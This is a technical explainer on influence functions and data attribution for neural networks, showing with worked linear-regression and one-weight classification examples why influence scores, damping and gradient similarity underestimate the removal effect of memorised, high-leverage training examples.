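# Why influence functions can miss training examples that a neural network has memorised

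## What an influence score estimates and how it is computed

An influence function is a formula for estimating how a trained model would have differed without a particular training example. It uses only one finished model, so no retraining is needed. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s and 1980s to find the data points on which a regression depends most, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted it to neural networks. For an example that the network has memorised, the estimated effect may be near zero even when training without that example would change the model a great deal.

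Much of the current interest in influence scores comes from fine-tuning, which means training a finished language model further on a smaller, specialised dataset. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on programming answers, some of which contain security holes, and the model then gives a harmful answer to a question unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and the developer will want to know which training examples caused it. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) ask whether all harmful examples contribute about equally, and they check their scores by filtering the data and retraining. *Concept Influence* (2026) applies the same kind of check to datasets that include insecure code, bad medical advice and faulty mathematics, and reports that examples within one category differ in how much misalignment they produce.

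Such scores work better on some models than on others. In *Follow the Gradient* (2026), a score that compares each training example with the model's harmful answers reached an AUC of 0.865 on a fine-tuned Mistral model but only 0.604 on a fine-tuned Qwen model. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, so random scoring would give 0.5.

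The loss is a number that measures how badly a model predicts one example. A language model's loss is high when it gives a low probability to the text that actually comes next. Training adjusts the parameters, the model's internal numbers, to lower the average loss. The gradient of the loss on an example gives the direction of parameter change that would alter that loss most quickly, and how quickly. It has one entry per parameter and is close to zero when small adjustments would hardly change the loss. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. It describes curvature, which is how fast the gradient changes as the parameters move. A slight push moves the parameters much further where curvature is low than where it is high.

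A checkpoint is a saved copy of the parameters at one moment of training. The base model is the model before the training run under study, even if it had already learned to follow instructions in an earlier run. The fine-tuned model is the model at the end of the run under study.

### The removal effect

The developer's question has an exact meaning. Train the model on all the data, train it again without example $z$, and compare some output of the two models, such as the probability of the harmful answer. The difference is the removal effect of $z$ on that output. If $\hat\theta$ stands for the parameters after training on everything, $\hat\theta_{-z}$ for the parameters after training without $z$, and $f$ for the output of interest, the removal effect is

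$$f(\hat\theta_{-z}) - f(\hat\theta).$$

An influence score is any number that estimates how much one training example affects a chosen output. We judge it here against the removal effect.

Directly measuring the effect of removing an example is simple but takes an impractical amount of computation. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) point out in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* that a dataset of $n$ examples requires $n+1$ training runs, one with all the data and one for each omission. Neural networks need even more runs, because the starting parameters and the order of the examples are random, so two runs on identical data produce different models. To separate the effect of one missing example from this noise, one has to repeat each run many times and average the results.

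In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) calculate that estimating one example's influence with a standard deviation of 0.1 takes on the order of a hundred training runs, which comes to millions of runs for a dataset of 50,000 examples. They instead trained each model on a random 70 per cent of the data and compared, for every example, the models that had seen it with those that had not, so the same set of models served for all the examples. This still took 4,000 models for CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images, and 2,000 for the much larger ImageNet. It also measures something slightly different, the average effect of an example on models trained with 70 per cent of the data. Training thousands of models is infeasible for large language models, where a single run may strain a budget.

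### From an adjustable weight to a formula

Koh and Liang's way around retraining begins by making deletion gradual. In the average training loss,

$$R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i, \theta),$$

every example carries a weight of $1/n$. Deleting an example means turning its weight down to zero. If one knows how the trained parameters respond to a very small turn, one can extrapolate to the whole of it.

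We add an adjustable amount $\epsilon$ to the weight of example $z$, and let $\hat\theta(\epsilon)$ be the parameters that minimise the new objective, $R(\theta) + \epsilon L(z,\theta)$. When $\epsilon = 0$, these are the parameters of the ordinary trained model. When $\epsilon = -1/n$, they are the parameters of the model trained without $z$, because the total weight of $z$ is then zero.

At a minimum the gradient of the objective vanishes, whatever the value of $\epsilon$:

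$$\nabla R(\hat\theta(\epsilon)) + \epsilon\, \nabla L(z, \hat\theta(\epsilon)) = 0.$$

Differentiate this condition with respect to $\epsilon$. The parameters depend on $\epsilon$, so the chain rule brings in second derivatives, and at $\epsilon = 0$ what remains is

$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(z, \hat\theta) = 0,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of $R$ at $\hat\theta$. Multiplying by the inverse of $H$ gives the rate at which the parameters move:

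$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z, \hat\theta).$$

The appendix to *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* reaches the same line through a Taylor expansion of the same condition. Extrapolating in a straight line to $\epsilon = -1/n$ turns the rate into an estimated parameter change, and one more use of the chain rule turns that into a change in the output:

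$$f(\hat\theta_{-z}) - f(\hat\theta) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

This is the form of the influence function used for removal. When $f$ is the loss on a test example, a positive value means that removing $z$ would raise the test loss, so $z$ was helpful.

The gradient of $z$ is the example's push on the parameters. The inverse Hessian converts this push into a change in the parameters, which is large in directions where the loss is flat and small where it curves sharply. Koh and Liang describe this as the resistance of the other training points to the removal of the example. The gradient of $f$ measures how much this change affects the output in question.

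For example, suppose the data are nine zeros and a ten, and the model is a single number fitted by least squares, with a loss of half the squared error. The best fit is the mean, 1. The gradient for the ten is $1 - 10 = -9$ and the Hessian is 1, so the formula predicts that deleting the ten will change the fit by $-9/10$. The actual change is $-1$, from 1 to 0. The formula's linear extrapolation recovers nine tenths of the removal effect because the fitted value is still far from the ten, which makes the gradient large.

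The derivation rests on three assumptions. First, the training loss must have a unique minimum, and training must have reached it, so that the parameters that minimise the objective define a single model to follow as $\epsilon$ changes. Second, the Hessian must be invertible. Koh and Liang secure the first two conditions by assuming that the loss is strictly convex, with one lowest point and upward curvature in every direction. Third, removing the example must not move the parameters far, since the formula uses only the slope and curvature at the point where training ended.

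Large neural networks routinely break the first two assumptions, for reasons given in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023). A network with more parameters than it needs to fit its data has many equally good minima, connected by directions in which the loss is flat. The curvature in those directions is zero, so inverting the Hessian would mean dividing by zero. Developers also usually stop training before the network converges, at a point where the Hessian may have negative curvature in some directions.

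### Damping, EK-FAC and gradient similarity

The usual fix is damping, which adds a positive constant $\lambda$ to every entry on the Hessian's diagonal before inverting it. A direction with curvature $s$ then contributes $1/(s+\lambda)$ instead of $1/s$, so its contribution stays finite when $s$ is zero. Koh and Liang used $\lambda = 0.01$ for a small image network that had not converged. The constant is hard to choose because there is often no true answer to tune it against. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that the calculation can diverge when $\lambda$ is too small, and a larger $\lambda$ shrinks the scores.

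Grosse and colleagues combine damping with a substitute for the Hessian, the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which treats the network's outputs as if they changed linearly with its parameters. It never has negative curvature, so adding damping always makes it invertible. These changes also alter what the formula estimates. Following earlier work by Bae and others, Grosse and colleagues interpret the damped score as estimating the more local effect of giving the example extra weight in the trained model while penalising any departure from the model's current parameters and predictions. This differs from the effect of retraining from scratch without the example, which is what a developer needs to know to clean a dataset.

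The remaining obstacle is the size of the Hessian, which has a billion billion entries for a model with a billion parameters. Koh and Liang avoided writing it out by computing $H^{-1}\nabla f$ iteratively, once per output, and then taking its dot product with the gradient of each training example. For language models, the common method is now EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). It treats each layer separately and approximates that layer's share of the Hessian as the Kronecker product of two much smaller matrices, one built from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs. It then re-estimates the curvature along each of the product's principal directions. Inverting the small matrices takes little compute, and damping only requires adding $\lambda$ to each curvature value.

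Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to compute influence scores for models of up to 52 billion parameters, analysing only their multilayer perceptron layers. They found it about as accurate as the older iterative method and far faster. They judged accuracy by the local question above, and leave open how well its answer reflects what happens in training. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) also favours EK-FAC, based on a test on a language model with under two million analysed parameters. A rival approximation gave poor estimates there and took about 120 times as much computation per pair of examples. Grosse and colleagues studied only pretrained models. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), a plain-language companion to their work, names fine-tuning as the next step,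 on the grounds that any of the methods used to align a model could have surprising consequences.

Gradient similarity takes less compute because it leaves out the Hessian. It compares the gradient of a training example with the gradient of the output of interest, using either the dot product or the cosine, which divides out the gradients' lengths and compares only their directions. *Follow the Gradient* uses a score of this kind. Some versions add up dot products over several checkpoints, so that gradients from earlier in training also count.

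### Memorised examples

In everyday speech a model memorises a text when it can recite it. Feldman and Zhang use a definition that depends on removal. For a training procedure $A$, a dataset $S$ and an example with input $x_i$ and label $y_i$, the degree of memorisation is

$$\Pr_{h \leftarrow A(S)}[h(x_i) = y_i] \;-\; \Pr_{h \leftarrow A(S \setminus i)}[h(x_i) = y_i],$$

the probability that a model $h$ gives the right label after training with the example, minus the same probability after training without it. The probabilities run over the randomness of training. Consider a photograph of a cat that someone has labelled "truck". Standard training usually fits even mislabelled images, so nearly every network that has seen the photograph will answer "truck", and hardly any other network will. Its memorisation value is close to 1. A typical, correctly labelled photograph of a cat scores near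 0, because the other cats in the dataset are enough to get it right.

Memorised examples are common, and many are legitimate but unusual. Feldman and Zhang estimated memorisation values of 0.3 or more for about 32 per cent of ImageNet's training images. Removing all of these images lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing a random set of the same size. They also found 1,462 test images whose accuracy depended noticeably on at least one memorised training image of the same class, and 1,298 of these depended on exactly one. An influence score that misses memorised examples therefore misses examples on which other predictions depend.

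Memorisation is a removal effect of an example on itself. The corresponding score is self-influence, an example's influence score on the model's loss for that same example. Putting the loss on $z$ in place of $f$ in the influence function gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

The gradient of $z$ now appears twice, so if it shrinks a hundredfold while the Hessian stays the same, self-influence falls by a factor of ten thousand.

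Once training is over, the gradient of the loss on a memorised example is usually close to zero. A photograph of a cat mislabelled "truck" strongly affects the parameter updates while the network still answers "cat", but by the end the network confidently answers "truck" and the loss on the photograph is tiny. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is the rate at which the loss changes with the network's output, multiplied by the rate at which the output changes with the parameters. For common losses, the first factor approaches zero as the prediction approaches the label, so the whole gradient does too. Hammoudeh and Lowd call the result a low-loss penalty, under which confidently predicted examples consistently look uninfluential. A large inverse Hessian can offset some of this, depending on the loss and the damping, but not if the gradient is exactly zero. Removing the photograph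 from the training set would have about the largest effect possible on the network's prediction for it, yet the formula estimates that effect by multiplying by a near-zero gradient.

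## An exact calculation in linear regression

In linear regression, a short formula gives the exact effect of removing a training example, without retraining. Comparing the influence function's estimate with this exact effect shows how large the estimate's error is and where it comes from. For a memorised example, the estimate can be a hundred times too small.

### Gradients at a minimum

At a minimum of the training loss, the gradient of the average loss is zero, so the examples' gradients cancel, but each one need not be zero. If they were all zero, every influence score would be zero for every fully trained model. In the earlier dataset of nine zeros and a ten, the ten's gradient of $-9$ cancels the zeros' gradients of 1 each.

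Individual gradients vanish when the model has enough freedom to fit each example separately. Take a linear model that predicts $x^\top\theta$ for an input vector $x$, with a loss of half the squared error. The residual of example $i$ is its target minus the model's prediction, $e_i = y_i - \hat y_i$, and the gradient of its loss is $-e_i x_i$. At the minimum, therefore,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i x_i = 0.$$

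With more examples than parameters, the input vectors are linearly dependent, so nonzero residuals can cancel in this sum. If the input vectors are linearly independent, which requires at least as many parameters as examples, the sum can be zero only if every residual is zero. The model then fits every target exactly, and every example's gradient is zero.

### Leverage and the deletion formula

Raise the target of example $i$ by one unit, refit the model, and its prediction for that example rises by some amount between 0 and 1. Statisticians call this amount the leverage of the example, $h_i$. If $X$ is the matrix whose rows are the input vectors, then

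$$h_i = x_i^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} x_i.$$

Leverage depends only on the inputs. It is high for an input unlike the others, because no neighbouring examples constrain the prediction there. The leverages add up to the number of parameters, so a model with 900 parameters and 1,000 examples has an average leverage of 0.9. In the dataset of ten numbers, the mean is the only parameter, and each number has a leverage of 0.1.

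The removal effect follows from the definition of leverage by an argument that *Ridge Regularization* (2020) credits to Golub and colleagues. Fit the model to all the examples except $i$, and let $m_i$ be its prediction for $x_i$. Now add an artificial example with input $x_i$ and target $m_i$. The model already fits it with zero loss, so refitting changes nothing. Then move the artificial target from $m_i$ to the real target $y_i$. The prediction moves by $h_i$ times as much:

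$$\hat y_i - m_i = h_i\,(y_i - m_i).$$

The left side is the size of the removal effect on the example's own prediction. The gap $y_i - m_i$ is how far the other data miss the target, and the residual is the part of this gap that remains after training on the example, $e_i = (1-h_i)(y_i - m_i)$. Putting the two together gives the deletion formula:

$$\text{removal effect} = \frac{h_i e_i}{1-h_i}.$$

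For the influence function, the gradient of the example is $-e_i x_i$, the Hessian is $X^\top X/n$ and the gradient of the prediction is $x_i$. Multiplying them as the formula requires gives

$$\text{influence estimate} = h_i e_i.$$

Removing an example moves the prediction away from its target, so the change has a minus sign, which both expressions omit. The estimate is the exact change multiplied by $1-h_i$, so it is too small.

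Suppose the other data miss an example's target by 10. The outcome then depends only on the leverage:

| Leverage | Residual | Removal effect | Influence estimate | Share of the effect recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 1 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 9 | 0.9 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 9.9 | 0.099 | 1% |

The first row is the ten among the nine zeros. Down the table, the removal effect rises towards its maximum of 10, while the estimate rises to 2.5 and then falls towards zero. The examples with leverages of 0.1 and 0.9 have the same estimate, although removing the second changes the model's prediction for it nine times as much. The last row is a memorised example, which the model predicts almost perfectly but would get wrong by 10 if trained without it.

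A small residual alone does not show that an example is memorised. If the other data already predict the target, the residual and the removal effect are both small, and the estimate is correct. A residual of 0.1 gives a removal effect of about 0.001 when the leverage is 0.01, and 9.9 when the leverage is 0.99.

Self-influence, which estimates the change in the example's own loss, is less accurate because it depends on the square of the residual. In the last row, removing the example raises its loss from 0.005 to 50, but the self-influence score $h_i e_i^2$ is 0.0099, about five thousand times too small.

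The error comes from extrapolating in a straight line. Removing a fraction $t$ of the example's weight moves the prediction by $t h_i e_i/(1 - t h_i)$. For the example with leverage 0.99, removing half the weight moves the prediction by about 0.1, removing 90 per cent moves it by 0.8, and removing 99 per cent moves it by 4.9, about half of the 9.9 from removing the example entirely. A model with enough freedom will fit an isolated example closely even when the example has very little weight, so nearly all of the effect comes from removing the last of the weight.

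Adding higher-order terms improves the estimate slowly. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that each further order of the expansion adds one term to the series $1 + h + h^2 + \dots$, which sums to $1/(1-h)$, where $h$ is the leverage. The influence function keeps only the first term, which does not depend on leverage. At a leverage of 0.99, a second-order estimate recovers 2 per cent of the effect, and it takes 69 terms to recover half.

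### Leverage and the ranking of examples

A developer looking for the examples behind some output may only need the right examples to rank first, even if every score is too small. If all examples had the same leverage $h$, the ranking would be correct, because for any prediction of a linear model, the effect of removing an example is the estimate multiplied by $1/(1-h)$. When leverage varies, the estimate is too small by the largest factor for the examples that most determine their own predictions, so the ranking can be wrong.

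Hu and colleagues study how to find the $k$ examples whose joint removal would raise a chosen output most. A common method scores every example with the influence function and takes the top $k$. Hu and colleagues prove that this method can fail in linear regression even when $k$ is 1, although researchers widely regard influence functions as accurate for linear models.

In the construction, only two targets depart from an exact linear relationship, the second by $p$ times as much as the first, and the first example has the higher leverage. The output is the prediction at a test input between the two, chosen so that removing any other example would not raise the prediction. As $p$ varies, the ratio of the second example's estimate to the first's takes every positive value. When the ratio is between 1 and $(1-h_2)/(1-h_1)$, the second example has the higher estimate, but the first has the larger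 removal effect, which is the estimate divided by $1-h$. With leverages of 0.9 and 0.5, this range runs from 1 to 5, so estimates of 1 and 2 give removal effects of 10 and 4. The proof shows that the estimates can rank examples in the wrong order, but it doesn't show how often this happens with real data.

Correcting each score for leverage does not solve the problem for groups. Suppose that a dataset contains $c$ identical copies of an example, each with leverage $h$. Removing one copy may change little because the others remain. According to Hu and colleagues, removing all of them changes the output by

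$$\frac{c(1-h)}{1-ch}$$

times as much as removing one. For two copies with a leverage of 0.49 each, the factor is 51. A model can therefore owe a behaviour to a cluster of near-duplicates even though each of them has a small removal effect, and no score for single examples will reveal this, however accurate it is. Effects can also cancel, so that removing two examples raises the output less than removing one of them.

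One remedy is to remove the top-scoring example, refit the model, score the remaining examples again and repeat. In tests on two tabular datasets and on images of handwritten digits, Hu and colleagues found that this procedure picked groups with more influence than scoring once did. It still fails if the most influential single example is not in the most influential group, which can happen when that group is a cluster of duplicates.

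### The Newton step and rescaled influence functions

The influence function uses the curvature of the loss over all the examples, including the one to be deleted. A high-leverage example supplies most of the curvature in its own direction, and deleting it removes that curvature. The influence function therefore underestimates how far the deletion moves the parameters.

A Newton step corrects this. It approximates a function by the quadratic with the same slope and curvature at the current point, and jumps to the minimum of that quadratic. Start from the trained parameters and take one such step on the loss of the remaining examples. Because all the gradients sum to zero at $\hat\theta$, those of the remaining examples sum to minus the gradient of the deleted one, so the step needs only that one gradient:

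$$\hat\theta_{-i} \approx \hat\theta + \left(nH - \nabla^2 L(z_i,\hat\theta)\right)^{-1} \nabla L(z_i,\hat\theta).$$

The influence function gives the same expression with only $nH$ inside the brackets. In linear regression, subtracting the example's curvature multiplies the estimated parameter change by exactly $1/(1-h_i)$. Squared error is quadratic, so the step reaches the true minimum and the result matches the deletion formula. For other losses, the curvature changes along the way, so the step is an approximation.

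A separate Newton step for every group of examples would take a lot of computation, since each group needs its own inverse Hessian. In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) instead compute the step for each example alone and add the results. In linear regression and similar models such as logistic regression, this means dividing each ordinary influence score by $1-h_i$, with the leverage $h_i$ suitably generalised. This rescaling requires no further matrix inversion, and in their experiments with logistic regression it predicted the effects of removing examples much better than the ordinary score did.

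Adding up single steps ignores how the removed examples interact. Rubinstein and Hopkins bound the resulting error by assuming that different examples affect the parameters in nearly unrelated directions, which is plausible for random high-dimensional data but false for duplicates. For the two copies with leverage 0.49, the rescaled scores add up to about four times a single plain score, but the true joint effect is a hundred times that plain score.

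Rubinstein and Hopkins also use the rescaling to explain why influence scores often correlate well with removal effects despite being too small. If most examples have similar leverage, the scores differ from the actual effects by a nearly constant factor.

### Examples that the model fits perfectly

Rescaling works only if the residual is nonzero. When the input vectors are linearly independent, every residual is 0 and every leverage is 1, so the deletion formula becomes zero divided by zero. The Newton step can't be computed either, because the remaining data don't determine the parameters in one direction, so the Hessian of the remaining loss has no inverse.

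The removal effect can still be large. Its value depends on which of the many perfect fits to the remaining data training produces. A standard choice is the fit with the smallest parameters, which is the limit of ridge regression as its penalty on large parameters shrinks to zero. The same limit exists for kernel regression, which predicts using a kernel, a measure of similarity between a new input and each training input.

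Let $K$ be the matrix of similarities between the training inputs, and $\rho$ the penalty. The residual of example $i$ is then $\rho\,[(K+\rho I)^{-1}y]_i$, and one minus its leverage is $\rho\,[(K+\rho I)^{-1}]_{ii}$. Both shrink to zero with $\rho$, but $\rho$ cancels when one divides the first by the second. What remains is the deletion formula for a perfect fit:

$$y_i - m_i = \frac{[K^{-1}y]_i}{[K^{-1}]_{ii}}.$$

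*Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019) derives it for linear and kernel regression. The full model predicts $y_i$ exactly, so this gap is the entire effect of removing the example.

Suppose there are two training examples, each with a similarity of 1 to itself and 0.9 to the other. If both targets are 10, the formula gives a removal effect of 1 for the first example, because a model trained only on the second would predict 9 for it. If the first target is still 10 but the second is 0, the removal effect is 10. The first example's residual is zero in both cases, and so is its influence estimate. The removal effect depends on how well the example's target agrees with those of similar examples, and the residual no longer reflects that agreement.

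This formula is relevant to neural networks because very wide networks trained with a small learning rate behave almost exactly like kernel regression, with a kernel built from the gradients of the network's output. In *Generalization Through The Lens Of Leave-One-Out Error*, Bachmann, Hofmann and Lucchi (2022) extended the formula to several classes and applied it to the kernel of an infinitely wide five-layer network, using 20,000 images from each of two standard datasets. They replaced a growing share of the labels with random ones. The model could fit all the labels at every noise level, so its training error did not distinguish good labels from bad. But the average error on left-out examples, measured against the correct labels, matched the error on separate test images almost perfectly at every noise level. Networks of ordinary width can depart from this kernel behaviour, so the formula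 is not exact for them.

### When examples and parameters are similar in number

Leverage is tiny when examples far outnumber parameters, and it is 1 when the model fits every example perfectly. *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (Cui, 2026) analyses the case in between, where the numbers of examples and parameters are both large and their ratio is fixed. The analysis covers linear models with a convex loss, a ridge penalty and standard Gaussian inputs. It measures an example's influence as $n$ times the squared distance that the parameters move when the example is left out.

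With few parameters and very many examples, this influence depends only on the example itself, but in Cui's setting it also depends on all the other training examples, which makes individual values hard to predict. Cui proves that their distribution across the training set still approaches a fixed curve, which one can calculate from a small set of equations. The proof builds on an approximation with almost the same form as the Newton step, which multiplies the example's gradient at the full fit by the inverse Hessian of the other examples.

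Cui derives an explicit curve for squared error from a conjectured extension of the main result. Most examples have little influence and a few have a great deal. The spread is narrower for models with lower test error. One factor in the curve corresponds to $(1-h)^2$ in the deletion formula and is the same for every example. The plain influence function would therefore be too small for every example in such uniform data but would still rank the examples almost correctly, as Rubinstein and Hopkins's explanation suggests. Real datasets with a few highly unusual inputs are not this uniform.

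Cui also considers logistic regression with two classes, where the decision boundary is the surface at which the model switches from one class to the other. On average, an example's influence falls with its distance from the boundary of a model trained without that example. Among examples at the same distance, those on the wrong side have the most influence. An example can lie far on the wrong side of this boundary and still end up on the right side once the model has trained on it, so a confident prediction by the final model does not mean that the example had little influence.

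## Confident predictions, curvature and damping in classification

The curvature of squared error stays the same however well the model fits an example. Classifiers and language models usually train on cross-entropy loss, whose curvature shrinks along with the gradient as the fit improves. The influence function multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the curvature, so a tiny gradient does not necessarily produce a tiny estimate.

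### How the gradient and the curvature shrink

Cross-entropy loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. It is easiest to differentiate in terms of the log-odds, $u = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 0 when $p$ is 0.5 and grows without limit as $p$ nears 1. Written this way, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-u})$, and its first two derivatives are

$$\frac{dL}{du} = -(1-p), \qquad \frac{d^2L}{du^2} = p(1-p).$$

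By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is the gradient of the log-odds multiplied by $-(1-p)$. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use this identity to study language models in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. The gradient of the log-odds with respect to the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities, always has a length between 1 and $\sqrt{2}$, so the loss gradient at the logits shrinks with confidence because of the factor $1-p$. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, prove more generally that for models with a single output, a lower loss always means a smaller gradient at the output under common losses, including this one and squared error.

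The curvature contains the factor $p(1-p)$, as Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) also note in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*. If the log-odds $u$ depend linearly on the parameters, an example adds $p(1-p)\,\nabla u\,\nabla u^\top$ to the Hessian before averaging. In a neural network, the log-odds are nonlinear in the parameters, which adds a second term, but that term contains the factor $1-p$ and so also vanishes as $p$ approaches 1.

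At $p = 0.9999$ the gradient factor is 0.0001 and the curvature factor is 0.00009999, so their ratio is almost exactly 1. The influence estimate also depends on how much curvature other examples supply in the same direction. If many examples supply it, their curvature stays in the denominator while the gradient approaches zero, so the estimate approaches zero too. That is often correct, because those examples would keep the prediction about the same after the deletion. If no other example supplies curvature in that direction, as may happen with a memorised example, the two small factors nearly cancel.

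### A model with one weight

Suppose that a weight $w$ serves a single example, and that the model gives the correct label a probability of $p = \sigma(w) = 1/(1+e^{-w})$. The weight is then the log-odds of the example. Training minimises

$$-\log \sigma(w) + \frac{c}{2}w^2.$$

The second term is weight decay, a penalty that pulls parameters towards zero. Without it, the loss would keep falling as $w$ grew and would have no minimum. The minimum lies where $1-p = cw$, so we can put it at any positive $w$ by choosing $c = (1-p)/w$. If we remove the example, only the penalty remains and the weight returns to 0, so the true change is $w$.

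The influence function estimates the size of this change as the gradient divided by the curvature. With damping $\lambda$, that is

$$\frac{1-p}{p(1-p) + (1-p)/w + \lambda}.$$

When $\lambda = 0$, the factor $1-p$ cancels and leaves $w/(1+pw)$.

| True change $w$ | Probability $p$ | Undamped estimate | Estimate with damping 0.01 | Raw gradient multiplied by itself, $(1-p)^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
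| 2 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.014 |
| 5 | 0.9933 | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.000045 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.91 | 0.0045 | 0.000000002 |

The undamped estimate rises towards 1 while the true change keeps growing, so its share of the true change falls from 36 per cent in the first row to 9 per cent in the last. This is the same leverage error as in linear regression. A Newton step subtracts the example's curvature first, so it divides $1-p$ by $c$ alone and gives exactly $w$.

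The undamped estimates at least put the three cases in the right order. With damping, the example whose removal moves the weight by 2 scores about 150 times as high as the one whose removal moves it by 10. This happens because once $1-p$ is well below $\lambda$, the damping makes up most of the denominator and the estimate is roughly $(1-p)/\lambda$. Correcting for leverage no longer helps, because a damped Newton step at $w=10$ also gives about 0.0045.

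Gradient similarity leaves out the Hessian, so nothing offsets the small factors. The dot product of the example's gradient with itself is about seven million times smaller in the last row than in the first. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, gradient sizes within one training set can vary by several orders of magnitude, so an example with a small gradient may have to align far better with the output of interest to rank above the others.

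The table understates the effect of damping because its dataset has only one example. A Hessian averages over all $n$ examples, which divides an isolated example's curvature by $n$ but leaves the damping constant unchanged. Suppose the same example is one of 1,000, no other example uses its weight, and the weight decay again puts the minimum at 5. Damping of 0.01 then has the same effect as damping of 10 in the formula above, and the estimate drops from 0.37 to 0.0007.

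### Why deep networks need damping

Damping can often be removed for logistic regression with weight decay, but a deep network's Hessian usually has no inverse without it. Even when the inverse exists, negative curvature can distort the result. For example, a curvature of $-0.001$ has an inverse of $-1000$, which reverses the predicted change and magnifies it. When the Hessian is estimated, the error may also be larger than the curvature of a confidently predicted example, and without damping the inverse would amplify that error along with the signal.

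Damping also helps methods that invert the Hessian by repeated small steps. In a direction with curvature $s$, each step of size $\eta$ multiplies the remaining error by $1-\eta(s+\lambda)$. If $s$ and $\lambda$ are both zero, the error never shrinks, and if $s+\lambda$ is negative, it grows. *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (2025) reports that accuracy rose sharply over about the first 200 steps and then levelled off. But stopping early acts rather like damping, because directions with little curvature converge last. In the one-weight model at $w=10$, 200 undamped steps of size 1 give an estimate of 0.009, about a hundredth of the 0.91 they would eventually reach.

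Another approach is to replace the Hessian with a matrix that is easier to invert. *TRAK* (2023) starts from the Newton step for logistic regression, which has $1-p$ in the numerator and a leverage correction containing $p(1-p)$ in the denominator. It treats a neural network as linear in its parameters near the end of training and uses compressed gradients of the log-odds in place of the inputs. The final score omits both the leverage correction and the $p(1-p)$ weights in the curvature matrix because neither had much effect on the estimates in tests, but they can matter a great deal for an isolated, memorised example. Without the weights, the curvature in the one-weight model is 1 at every level of confidence, and the score is $1-p$.

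The damping value strongly affects measured accuracy. Wang and colleagues tested several methods on two image classifiers and the language model GPT-2. They retrained each model on 50 random subsets of its data, added up the scores of the examples in each subset, and measured the rank correlation between these totals and the retrained models' outputs. For one version of the influence function, raising the damping from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled this correlation. Accuracy tended to rise with damping up to a point and then fall, and the best settings differed between models and datasets. Wang and colleagues also prove, under technical assumptions, that a little damping usually improves accuracy on a closely related measure.

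The same increase in damping cuts the estimate in the one-weight model at $w=10$ from 0.30 to 0.0045. The two results are compatible because a test on random subsets adds up many scores. Damping can improve the total by reducing noise in most of them, even while it erases the scores of a few memorised examples. A developer who tunes damping on such a test is therefore tuning it for typical examples.

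Influence functions are meant to avoid retraining, so retraining dozens of models to choose one constant also defeats their purpose. Wang and colleagues propose a rule that needs less computation. They calculate a ratio between 0 and 1 from the finished model's gradients and choose the damping at which its average is closest to 0.5. In their experiments, this was much better than no damping and often close to the best value. The rule also has the limitation just described, because they designed it for the same measure of accuracy.

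Some scores are less sensitive to damping. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) compares four scores for groups of examples on two small image datasets, using EK-FAC with damping from 0.005 to 0.1. The rank correlation with retraining stayed nearly constant for two of the scores, including the one the paper proposes, and was somewhat less stable for the other two. The scores themselves can still change in size while this correlation stays steady. In the one-weight model at $w=10$, the estimate falls twentyfold as damping increases across the same range.

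### Loss, logit or margin as the measured output

So far the output has been the weight itself, which equals the log-odds in this model. Researchers often trace the loss on a prediction instead. The gradient of that loss has its own factor, $1-q$, where $q$ is the probability the model gives to the traced answer. If the model is confident in both the training example and the answer, the score contains two small factors.

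Self-influence shows how much this matters, because the output is measured on the removed example itself. At $w=10$, removing the example raises its loss from 0.000045 to 0.69, but the undamped influence function predicts a rise of 0.000041, about 17,000 times too small. For the change in log-odds, the estimate is 0.91 and the true change is 10, so the estimate is about 11 times too small.

For a single traced answer, $1-q$ is the same for every training example, so it doesn't change their ranking. It does change rankings by self-influence, where each example has its own factor, and rankings that combine several outputs. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) deliberately uses this effect to trace a language model's preference for grammatical over ungrammatical sentences. Its loss weights each pair by $\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the margin by which the model prefers the grammatical sentence,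 so a pair with a margin of 5 gets about 75 times less weight than a pair with a margin of 0. This suits a study of weak preferences, but someone looking for the source of a firmly learned behaviour would want to give more weight to pairs with large margins.

Measuring a logit or the log-odds (which many papers on influence also call a margin) removes the factor on the output side. But a fall in log-odds from 20 to 10 then counts as much as a fall from 5 to $-5$, although only the second changes the model's answer.

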